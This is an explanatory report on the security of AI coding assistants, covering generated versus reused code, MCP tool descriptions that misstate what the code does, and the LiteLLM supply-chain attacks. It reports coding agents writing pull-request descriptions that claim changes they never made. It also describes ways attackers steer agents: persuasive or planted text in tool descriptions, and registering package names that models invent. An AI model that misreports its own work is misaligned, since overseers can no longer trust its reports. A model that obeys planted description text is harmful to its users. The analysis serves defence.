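The benefit of reuse can be clear even for a single function. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked seven models for a web page that returns an image whose name appears in the page's address. Google's Gemini wrote code that opened whatever file the name pointed to, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` could fetch a system file instead of an image. IBM's watsonx called `send_from_directory`, a library function that only returns files inside the image folder. The library's developers had already written that check, so watsonx didn't have to generate it. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well avoid Gemini's mistake.

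Real projects contain many such functions, and an assistant has to find them. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CASE-Bench, a set of 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, the researchers took the project as it was just before its developers fixed the vulnerability and removed the vulnerable code, typically about ten lines. The model had to write the missing code from a description of what it should do that didn't mention any attack or defence. The researchers then ran ordinary tests on the new code and attacked it with a working exploit.

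SWE-agent's code worked in about 70% of runs, but it also withstood the exploit in only about 16%. Claude Code did slightly better, at 74.0% and 18.4%. More than half of all attempts passed every ordinary test but were still exploitable.

These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because every task comes from a place where the project's own developers had made a mistake. Their original code would have scored zero. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, are also no longer the newest. CASE-Bench is more useful as evidence about *safeguards*, the project's existing functions and rules for preventing an attack. In 104 of the tasks, a secure solution depended on a function or rule specific to the project.

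One task came from the GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, an image library. An image of zero width made the reader divide by zero, although the library's readers for other formats already rejected such images. When GPT-5.4 was given code containing the check from one of those readers, it reproduced the check, and its code was safe in every run. With four other selections of code that lacked the check, its code passed the ordinary tests but the exploit worked in every run.

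Yu and colleagues measured the effect across tasks by giving three models the relevant safeguards and then removing one kind at a time. Withholding the safe function lowered the share of secure solutions by 8.1 percentage points, and withholding the functions that validate input lowered it by 6.7. Most of the lost solutions still worked but had become exploitable. The drop was nearly as large when irrelevant code of the same length replaced the safeguard, so the shorter prompt doesn't explain it.

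Agents that explored the projects on their own saw the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs. They mostly searched for what they needed to make the code work: 71% of their search queries were for functional things such as a file format, and 9% were for a security concept. When agents did see the safeguard, they didn't use it 41% of the time.

| What the agent did | Secure solutions |
|---|---|
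| Saw the safeguard and used it | 34.5% |
| Saw it but didn't use it | 15.8% |
| Never saw it | 12.7% |

Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since agents may find safeguards more easily when the problem is easier. A safe function can't help an assistant that never finds it, and finding it is often not enough. Even when Yu and colleagues gave six models all the relevant safeguards and the path an attack would take, only 24.8% of solutions were secure, compared with 12.6% when the models saw only the file they were editing. Names matter here, as they did in LILO. Giving a safeguard a neutral name throughout the project lowered the rate by 3.1 points.

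CASE-Bench supports using existing security work, whether a model calls a check or copies it into its own code, as GPT-5.4 did with the GIF reader. Because a model could do either, CASE-Bench does not directly compare reuse with generation.

### How agents choose packages

The 1% in the example also assumes that projects install the audited version of the parser. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes that agents and people made to the dependencies of popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. But 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices, compared with 13% of people's, needed a new major version to fix them,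 which can break the code that uses the package.

A dependency change can also remove a vulnerability. Agents made 826 changes that fixed known vulnerabilities and 924 that introduced them, so introductions outnumbered fixes by 98. People made 1,975 changes that fixed known vulnerabilities and 659 that introduced them, so fixes outnumbered introductions by 1,316.

This comparison is poor evidence that agents do worse than people at the same task, because Singla and colleagues didn't know whether the two groups were doing the same kind of work. Their totals suggest they weren't, since the human pull requests changed almost ten dependencies each on average and the agents' pull requests changed fewer than two. Someone who sets out to update all of a project's packages will fix many old vulnerabilities, while an agent adding a feature has little opportunity to. The people also introduced 305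 critical vulnerabilities, slightly more than the agents' 290. The study is still good evidence that agents choose vulnerable versions when safer ones exist.

It is also unclear how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, in the 1.3% of pull requests that added any, while Singla and colleagues' figures from the same dataset imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems and Twist and Zhang covered four languages, but that difference seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap. The two teams probably counted different things as additions.

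In Twist and Zhang's count, the new dependencies were disproportionately tools for testing and development. These don't normally run in the finished product, though a malicious one would still run on the developer's machine. Agents also used the standard library, the collection of functions that comes with a programming language, in 19.4% of pull requests. This kind of reuse is particularly safe because everyone who uses the language shares the code, and it requires no separate package from a registry.

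Agents can also concentrate risk by choosing the same libraries for many projects. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, cite a survey of 2,430 requests to three versions of Claude Code. The agent wrote its own solution in 12% of cases, and the libraries it chose most often changed with the model. In one version change, the database library Drizzle completely replaced Prisma. When millions of people use the same agent, a new model can move many projects onto the same package at once. Lulla and Zhang found no controlled experiment on what makes agents import a library or write their own code, and have published a plan for one.

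### Replacing packages with generated code

The LiteLLM attack led Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, to argue in March 2026 that developers should install fewer packages, because any installation could bring in a poisoned package from deep inside the dependency tree. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports that Karpathy proposed having a model "yoink" functionality, or copy the part a project needs into the project's own code, but only where the function is simple enough. *litellm Supply Chain Attack* quotes Karpathy as saying that "Classical software engineering would have you believe that dependencies are good", a view Karpathy thinks developers need to reconsider.

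Some people who write such packages expect the same change. In *The fate of “small” open source*, Lawson (2025) discusses blob-util, a set of JavaScript helpers for binary data that Lawson wrote about ten years earlier. It still gets more than five million downloads a week, but Lawson thinks most developers would now happily have a model write the functions, which would also avoid the supply-chain risk of another dependency. Huntley goes further, arguing in an essay quoted in Conffab's *what is the point of libraries* that if a function is common enough to have a trustworthy package, the training data contains enough examples for a model to generate it.

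But the training data also contains common mistakes, as Open Source Security (2025) pointed out a few months before Karpathy's post. Developers who replace their packages with generated code become responsible for every flaw in it and for keeping it up to date.

Another reply is that private copies of generated code get no shared review. If even a small share of a popular library's users read its code, all of its users benefit. Someone who finds a flaw in a private copy can fix that copy and may suspect that other projects that used the same model have the same flaw, but has no easy way to find or warn them.

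AI has weakened this reply, because a model can audit code that no person would have time to read. Open Source Security called this idea "wishful thinking" in November 2025. Three months later, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) noted that AI tools were finding unknown flaws even in code that experts had tested heavily, and argued that there was every reason to expect the same for generated code. Each project would still have to run the audit and act on the results. The same tools also cast doubt on the example's 1%, since they find flaws in libraries that people thought were well checked.

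Zöller worries more about the long run. If developers can solve a problem with a couple of prompts, fewer will use libraries, report problems to the maintainers, or publish new libraries. In the example, the shared parser would become more likely to have a flaw as projects stopped using it. Generating code to avoid a package may be sensible for one project but make the library slightly worse for everyone else.

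Generated code may also depend on outside components. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave more than 400,000 prompts to four GPT and Llama models. The models' code referred to packages, web domains and GitHub accounts that didn't exist, any of which an attacker could register. It also used outdated and vulnerable components. Those models are old, but it is still true of Karpathy's proposal that generating a function removes a supplier only if the new code doesn't bring in another one.

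### Which functions are worth generating?

Small helper functions are usually better generated than reused. Open Source Security gives the example of left-pad, a package that adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. A developer can read such a function in a minute and test it thoroughly, and it will rarely need fixing. Checks by thousands of other users therefore make it hardly any safer, and depending on the package adds the risk that an attacker could steal its maintainer's account.

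Cryptography is the clearest case for reuse. Code that encrypts and decrypts every message correctly can still leak the key, for instance through small differences in running time, and ordinary tests won't reveal this. In a sample task that Singla and colleagues wrote for their planned benchmark, an agent must verify a digital signature. It passes if it calls an approved cryptography library and fails if it writes the cryptography itself. Even Huntley leaves cryptography to cryptographers who use AI.

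The case for reuse is also strong for parsers that read files from untrusted sources, because an attacker can choose the input. A generated parser may read every normal invoice correctly but fail on a malicious one. The gap in CASE-Bench between code that works and code that is secure reflects this difference. But reused parsers have flaws too. The GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, a library used by other programs, was vulnerable until the developers fixed it. Because those programs shared the library, one fix could protect them all, provided that they updated. Many reused components are never updated, as Gao, Baltes and colleagues found for skills.

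A project that already has a suitable library should normally use it, even for something a model could easily write, because this adds no new supplier. In another of Singla and colleagues' sample tasks, the agent has to read dates in a standard format. The project already has a library for this, so the agent fails if it writes its own parser or adds a new package.

When code must enforce rules about who may do what, the code to reuse is usually the project's own, because no public package contains those rules and a model can't infer them from its training. In one CASE-Bench task, changing a patient's record in OpenEMR, a medical records system, required a specific permission. Models produced secure solutions in 0 of 18 attempts when they saw only the file they were editing, and in 12 of 18 when they also saw the project's safeguards. Across all tasks that depended on a project's own rules,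 seeing the safeguards raised the share of secure solutions by 17.0 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points on tasks where generic checks were enough.

Many functions fall between these cases, and Open Source Security doubts that anyone yet knows which ones are safer to reuse than to generate. Code length is a poor guide, since a function that compares two passwords can be as short as left-pad and still leak information through its timing.

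## What happens when a function's description is wrong?

A tool on a public MCP server had the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." An assistant with a confidential contract to convert would have good reason to prefer it to an online converter, but the tool's code uploaded the PDF to an external service. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a false promise to do the work on the user's machine. The tool's author may have used "local" to mean only that the file starts out there. The assistant can't tell which meaning applies because it never sees the code.

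Unlike ordinary documentation, a function's description matters for security because the model has to rely on it to decide whether the function suits the task, what data to pass to it, and whether the action is risky enough to check with the user first.

Wrong descriptions are less of a problem for generated code, because no later assistant chooses a one-off script by its description. But a model that relies on incorrect documentation for a package will call the package's functions incorrectly. *Context Matters* (2026), which studies how models summarise code, warns that incorrect documentation can lead to vulnerabilities in this way.

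### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can see and C is the code. Let Φ(D) be the functionality that the description claims and Φ(C) the functionality that the code provides. Let Ψ(D) be the effects on the surroundings that the description discloses, such as changed files or network traffic, and Ψ(C) the effects that the code has. The tool has a description-code inconsistency if

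Φ(D) ≠ Φ(C) or Ψ(C) ⊈ Ψ(D)

A function's description is wrong if the function does something other than what is described, or if it has an effect that the description leaves out. A description can warn of an effect that never happens without being wrong.

The paper divides these mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrates them with a tool for finding files. The first four concern functionality and the last three concern side effects.

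| Subtype | Description | What the code does | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage | Φ(D) ⊂ Φ(C) |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files | Φ(C) ⊂ Φ(D) |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file | Φ(D) ∩ Φ(C) = ∅ |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches by name | Φ(D) has no single meaning |
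| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first | A costly effect in Ψ(C) but not in Ψ(D) |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder first | A lasting change in Ψ(C) but not in Ψ(D) |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search text to a remote server | A flow of sensitive data in Ψ(C) but not in Ψ(D) |

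The subtypes overlap. For instance, a search that secretly includes cloud storage also sends the search text to the cloud provider. Applying the definition also takes some judgement, because no short description can list everything a program does. Few people would call a search tool's description misleading because it doesn't mention that the tool writes a line to a log. Any count of inconsistencies therefore depends on which omissions whoever is counting considers important.

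### How the checker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to make this judgement for thousands of tools. Without running a tool's code, it first collects the tool's description, the function that the tool starts with, other functions from the same project up to three levels deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests.

A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the two, but its answer depends on how the question is phrased. *CASCADE* (2026), which detects mismatches by generating tests, notes that models can give very different answers to similar questions. In *DocPrism* (2025), models given standard prompts for finding inconsistencies flagged 90–97% of functions, which makes the flag almost useless. A more careful method reduced this to 14–19%.

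DCIChecker prompts the model with two opposite questions, whether the description is consistent with the code and whether it is inconsistent. Each answer includes a label, a subtype if there is one, and the reasons. If the two labels match, the checker accepts that label. Otherwise, in an arbitration step, the model rechecks the code against both sets of reasons and decides whether the supposed mismatch is real or trivial.

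The researchers tested this on 400 real tools that they had also checked by hand, of which 197 were inconsistent.

| Method | Tools flagged | Correctly flagged | Inconsistent tools missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 97 | 93 | 104 | 73.0% |
| Reversed question only | 250 | 197 | 0 | 86.75% |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 5 | 96.75% |

Asking only the direct question missed more than half of the inconsistent tools, and asking only the reversed question produced 53 false alarms. Arbitration was needed for 153 of the 400 tools.

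The 96.75% accuracy makes the checker look better at finding inconsistencies than it probably is. Half of the 400 tools were ones it had flagged, although it flags only about one in nine in practice. Among the 200 it had passed, five (2.5%) were inconsistent. If that rate holds for the roughly 15,100 tools it passed in the full study, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and caught about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five tools.

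Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute. On the same 197 inconsistent tools, the code scanners Semgrep and Bandit raised alerts for five and 34 respectively, and Agent Scan, which is designed for assistants' tools, raised alerts for 50. These programs look for other problems, so a clean result is weak evidence that a tool's description is right.

### What the checker found

The full study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker found 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) to be inconsistent. The 19,200 include 2,170 tools that had no description to check, and without them the rate is 11.2%. Many of these descriptions are probably missing because the Python toolkit for MCP can build a tool's description from the documentation inside the function, so a developer who writes no documentation publishes a tool with a blank description.

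At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 35% of the servers, but 183 servers, about 8% of the total, had 60% of the inconsistent tools.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. The four functionality subtypes together made up 75.2%. Undeclared side effects, which include the most obvious security problems, made up the other 24.8%, or about 470 tools. That is just under 3% of the tools with a description.

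Many of the other overclaims only waste time, but some create security risks by promising safeguards that the code lacks. One tool placed orders on a cryptocurrency exchange, and its description included the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code had no such prompt and submitted orders immediately. An assistant that would normally ask before spending money might not do so because it expected the tool to ask. Another tool promised to run database queries "safely" but executed any command it received and saved the changes.

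Other mismatches affected the task or the user's data. A tool described as a weather service returned exchange rates. A tool for saving generated code also made the file executable. A tool that was supposed only to repeat a message added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply, which would put the key in the assistant's context.

Shi and colleagues found these cases by reading code and did not run the tools against live systems. The examples therefore show what would happen if an assistant called the tools, but they are not reports of harm to users.

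### Why other counts are higher or lower

Studies of skills report very different rates of mismatches. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) looked for undisclosed security behaviour in 4,556 skills that contain code, and human reviewers confirmed it in 9.4%. In *SkillConsist* (2026), reviewers found at least one inconsistency in 259 (52%) of the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports a rate of 67.4% for 488 skills from GitHub.

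Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. The first study put another 24.3% of skills in a separate category for descriptions that were merely less detailed than the code. The third counted any mismatch in a skill, and as its title suggests, many of these may not be dangerous when the skill runs. A skill is also usually larger than a single MCP tool, with long instructions as well as scripts, so it has more places for a mismatch.

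Which type seems most common also depends on what a study counts. *SkillConsist* included every type, and about half of its 442 inconsistencies were claims that nothing in the skill implemented. Only 41 were undeclared behaviours. In the study of security behaviour, however, the largest group was skills that read passwords or access keys and sent them to an outside service, with no mention of this in their descriptions. Overclaiming seems to be the most common mistake, but security reviewers should look for undeclared data flows first.

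Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked more broadly at description quality. They collected 10,831 MCP servers by March 2025 and sorted the defects in their descriptions into 18 categories. They found 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning. This can be dangerous even if the assistant chooses the right function. Suppose a description defines `days` as the number of days of backups to keep, but the code uses it as the number to delete. An assistant that wants to keep 30 days of backups will delete 30 days' worth instead.

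The most common defect was repeated tool names, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of the servers according to the paper. Many developers use generic names such as `read_file`, and an assistant connected to several servers can confuse one `read_file` with another. A repeated name is not in itself a description-code inconsistency, since it may describe the code accurately. The survey also found 773 cases of missing side effects and 3,093 with no description of what the tool returns.

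These counts are less reliable than those of Shi and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, identified the problems, and *DocPrism* shows how easily a model can flag too many. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, and the number of servers has grown since.

### When a model writes the description

When a model auto-documents a function, it may rely on examples of the function's use. These examples show what the function usually does, but they are less likely to show what happens when an input is missing, what must be true before the call, or what else the function changes.

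Suppose an assistant has written this function and saved it for later:

```python
def share_file(path, recipients=None):
    link = upload(path)
    if recipients:
        restrict(link, recipients)
    return link
```

The function uploads a file, which creates a link that anyone can open. If the caller names recipients, it then restricts the link to them. In every task so far, the assistant was sending a file to particular colleagues, so it always named them. From these examples, a model writes the description "Uploads a file and returns a link that the recipients can open", which is true of all of them.

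A month later, the user asks the assistant to upload a spreadsheet of salaries so they can open it at home. The assistant finds `share_file`, sees that `recipients` is optional, and leaves it out because the user doesn't want to share the file with anyone. The function returns a working link, the user opens the spreadsheet, and nobody notices that the link is public.

No one acted maliciously, and an ordinary test of the upload would pass. But by the definition above, Ψ(C) includes public access to the file and Ψ(D) does not. Seeing more examples would help only a little. If 5% of calls leave out the recipients and the model sees five random calls, the chance that none shows the problem is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A model that reads the code could notice the missing `else`, but it would also have to realise the omission is worth mentioning.

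Grand and colleagues report that the GPT models in LILO sometimes produced "unclear or even incorrect documentation", even though the functions were short. In the drawing tasks, the model named two polygon-drawing functions for their steps, moving and rotating, but not for the result. It also reused earlier statements where they no longer held. It correctly wrote that one function increased an angle on each step, then wrote something similar about a second function, where it was unclear which angle it meant. It also wrote that a third function doubled a length that was actually constant.

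Documentation did not improve drawing, which Grand and colleagues blame on such errors. A misunderstood function there only produced a wrong picture, but an assistant that misunderstands a function like `share_file` can expose someone's data.

### How often are model-written descriptions wrong?

Recently measured error rates vary with the difficulty of the task. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model listed the features of two software projects, and a person found that 7 of the 114 features it reported as present (6.1%) were not. The rate was 1.8% for Mattermost, a mature messaging program, and 10.3% for the other project. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models answered harder questions about code, and on average 58.3% of the answers included something invented. However, the benchmark had only 15 questions, and the models dated from 2025.

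Coding agents also describe their own changes when they submit pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 of these and found that 1.7% had descriptions that matched the code poorly. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of the 432 full or partial mismatches that the researchers classified by hand, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% understated what it had changed. The true rate may be higher than 1.7%, because the scoring method caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a test sample.

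*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agents' descriptions matched their changes slightly better than people's did, scoring 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure of similarity in meaning. But such scores reflect the general subject of a text, so a description of `share_file` that left out the public link would probably score almost as well as one that mentioned it.

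For security, omissions in a description matter as much as errors. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) propose a strict test for both. A description passes if a model can use it and the rest of the file to rewrite the function so that it behaves as before in the project's tests. Descriptions that a model wrote in one attempt passed for 81 of 238 functions, or 34.0%. When the model repeatedly compared the rewritten code with the original and corrected the description, the rate rose to 53.4%.

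The model that wrote both the descriptions and the new code was GPT-4.1 nano, which is small and dated, so some of the failures may reflect its limited coding ability. Eghbali and colleagues also found that model-written descriptions can be better than developers' documentation. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of the results in a set of tests when given a description written in one attempt, compared with 58.3% when given the developers' documentation. Developers often write no documentation, which may explain part of the difference.

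One of the paper's examples shows how a false statement about security can pass even this test. The function sets which websites may read a server's responses in a user's browser. If the administrator hasn't chosen any, the code sets an empty list. According to the description that the method generated and accepted, this permits all websites, but an empty list of permitted sites would normally permit none. The paper doesn't comment on this. The test doesn't detect the wrong explanation because a model can still rebuild the code correctly from the words "empty tuple" (a tuple is a kind of list) in the description.

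Having a person read the description instead of the code has similar limits. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) found that plain-language documentation exposed a large share of bugs, including code that silently returned a substitute value instead of an error. The bugs it did not expose typically involved details such as what arguments mean, how return values are handled, and side effects. *Context Matters* lists these among the details likely to be wrong in model-written documentation. It recommends treating such documentation as a draft for a developer to check.

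### Mistakes, outdated text and deception

An honest mistake, as with `share_file`, calls for a different response from deliberate deception or outdated text, which can result when the software around a skill changes. But it is often impossible to tell the three apart from the code. The tool that added a secret key to its replies could be a trap or a demonstration that someone forgot to clean up. For this reason, Shi and colleagues avoid accusing individual developers. Their data suggest that habit plays a large part. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency, as we would expect if a developer had copied the same template or repeated the same mistake.

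A consistency check works best against the two innocent causes. A developer can run it when writing a description and again whenever the code changes, and will usually be glad to fix what it finds. A deceptive author can get around it. Shi and colleagues checked published source code, but the operator of a remote server can run different code. An author can also accurately describe a harmful function, such as one that uploads a user's files to an unknown company, or put malicious instructions for the model in a description that otherwise matches the code.

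### Descriptions written to win

A description can also mislead an assistant without containing any false statements about the code. When several functions could do a job, the assistant has little besides their descriptions to help it choose, so it may treat praise in a description as evidence that the function is better.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave models a request and two tools to choose from. The tools' descriptions stated the same basic facts, but one added uncheckable praise, such as "world-class" or a mention of the tool's popularity. Each pair appeared in both orders. Four kinds of praise together made GPT-5.4 nano 44 percentage points more likely to choose the praised tool, and GPT-5.4 mini 43 points more likely. A specific, verifiable fact about the tool worked no better than the praise.

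Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file, praise raised nano's selection rate for that tool from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Praise never led them to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. It also had almost no effect when the praised tool requested access to more data than the task needed. This is reassuring for security, but the user's instructions in that test stated outright that the task needed no personal data, which real users rarely do.

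These results cover two small models and a choice between only two tools. In a less controlled experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured the tool with more sales language, but less strongly than the other four models. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, found that one sentence praising a tool and urging the model to use it whenever possible increased GPT-4.1's use of the tool more than sevenfold. The newer model in SkillSec-Eval mostly ignored direct commands but was still influenced by false endorsements, so resistance to one kind of persuasion may not carry over to another.

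Honest authors can also benefit from a model's tendency to choose servers by their descriptions. Wang, Li and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did similar work and rewrote one description in each group to be clearer, more complete and more accurate. GPT-4o-mini then chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The model couldn't see the code, so it had no way to know which description was accurate. It must have responded to qualities such as clarity and detail, which a dishonest author can imitate.

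Wang also shows why tool authors have an incentive to exaggerate even if they would prefer not to. Assistants use a tool more when its description praises it, whatever its competitors do, so each author gains by adding praise. Once every author has added it, none has an advantage, and the assistant has to choose among descriptions that all make the same boasts.

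## How do attackers reach assistants through shared libraries?

A persuasive description helps an attacker only while an assistant is choosing a package. An attacker who can alter a package that assistants already use can deliver malicious code with the next download. This happened to LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, on 24 March 2026.

### From a security scanner to a poisoned package

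The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in the automated system that tests and builds their package. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP took over a service account and used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also pointed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in automated builds, to malicious code. A build that specified an old version by its tag could therefore get the malicious code instead.

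Build systems are valuable targets because they often hold the credentials for publishing software. LiteLLM's maintainers believe attackers stole credentials through Trivy and used them to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI (*Security Update*, 2026). The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it there would not have revealed the attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious versions of a second package, telnyx, to the same theft.

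The two LiteLLM versions started their malware differently. In 1.82.7, it was in the code for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 added `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs `.pth` files every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the malware (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected the keys developers use to log in to other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but wasn't. On a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, it also tried to read every stored secret and install a backdoor on each machine. Attackers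 could use some of the stolen credentials to publish other packages. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as each attack yields new credentials.

### The developer who never installed it

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, reported the malware to PyPI after receiving it by accident. The engineer's own project was safe, since it used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and excluded versions from 1.77.3 onward. But the coding assistant Cursor was set up to load a FutureSearch MCP server that the company had mostly stopped using. Cursor started the server with uvx, a tool that downloads a Python program and its dependencies, then runs the program. The server needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so at 10:58 UTC uvx fetched version 1.82.8, six minutes after the attackers uploaded it.

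Neither the engineer nor a model had selected LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes the cause as "No prompt injection, no LLM trickery, just an unpinned dependency". Even a model that resisted every malicious instruction would not have prevented the attack, because the code ran before the model had processed any input.

A mistake in the malware exposed it. The malware first started another Python process, which ran the `.pth` file again and started another, and so on. About 11,000 processes froze the laptop, and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. The malware had begun to install a backdoor two minutes earlier, but the restart left the backdoor's file empty.

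FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains the engineer's conversation with Claude Code during the investigation. Claude first blamed a runaway loop in Claude Code and said the suspicious commands were not malware. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude found the malicious file. At 11:58 it downloaded the package again in an isolated container and confirmed that PyPI was still offering it. The engineer alerted PyPI and the maintainers and published a warning at 12:02. The engineer later reopened Cursor, which triggered the malicious package a second time.

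The assistant's software delivered the malware. Its model first gave a harmless explanation for it, then found it within half an hour. FutureSearch says it suffered little damage and leaked no user data, although the attackers may have received some of the engineer's keys before the laptop froze. Karpathy pointed out that without the mistake, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

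### Who received the malware, and who escaped?

According to PyPI, the malicious versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes before it quarantined them, which blocked further downloads. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46, but both figures must be wrong, because the engineer made a test download at 11:58, 79 minutes after LiteLLM says the attack began at 10:39. PyPI's timeline fits the engineer's record, with the first report coming 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine, so the widely repeated figure of 47,000 is much too low.

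Download counts also roughly indicate how many users accept whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. During the attack there were about 780 malicious downloads a minute (119,000 divided by 152 minutes). PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations didn't pin a version. There may be fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

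Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version avoided the malware, as did those who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with pinned dependencies. But pinning LiteLLM in one's own project didn't always help, as the FutureSearch engineer discovered. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Anyone who installed one of those packages during the attack could have received the malware without knowing that the package depended on LiteLLM.

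Sharing also helped to end the attack. Users sent PyPI 13 reports, and its quarantine protected everyone who hadn't yet downloaded the malicious versions.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers built a new release system with more checks and began signing their Docker images. On 21 October, that system published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The maintainers noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

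On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found the GitHub token that the agents used to submit their changes. The agents needed only enough access to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. It let the attacker steal two engineers' tokens, override the protections on the release repository and make that repository fetch malicious code.

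A release also needed one person to start it and another to approve it. Normally the approval had to come from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang admit that keeping the stricter rule might not have helped, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch it off.

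The October attack was harder to detect from outside. In March, the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, which was a visible warning sign. In October, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged, the company's own system built, signed and published the malware, so a check that the package came from the official release system would have passed. The official Docker images, which had been safe in March, were malicious too. PyPI offered the bad version for about 1 hour 43 minutes, and the Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer.

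An attack that came between these two shows how writing the code instead can help. On 11 May, security researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including mistralai, a package for calling the models of the French company Mistral. LiteLLM also calls those models, but its developers had written their own requests to Mistral's service instead of using mistralai, so the malware never ran in LiteLLM. A model could easily generate such requests for a project that needs only one or two providers. This partly supports Karpathy's proposal to replace simple dependencies with generated code, but LiteLLM still sends its requests through another package, httpx, and an attack on that package would have reached it.

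### Look-alike and invented names

PyPI says most malware on its site arrives in new packages, unlike the LiteLLM malware, which attackers put into a package people already used. Some of the new packages are *typosquats*, whose names resemble those of popular packages. A developer who means to install `requests` but types `reqeusts` could get an attacker's code. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI each day, so its staff rely partly on outside researchers to scan them and report malware.

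A model is less likely to mistype a name than to invent one that sounds right. An attacker can put many programming questions to a popular model, note which nonexistent packages keep appearing in its answers, and register those names. Suppose a model invents a particular name once in 10,000 answers. One developer will probably never see it, but a million answers would contain it about 100 times, and each could lead someone to install the attacker's package. We can't tell from Li and Gao's results how often today's assistants make this mistake, because the models they tested are too old. Invented names mainly threaten assistants that generate code, unlike typosquatting, which is mainly a risk for people and assistants that reuse packages.

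### What malicious skills do

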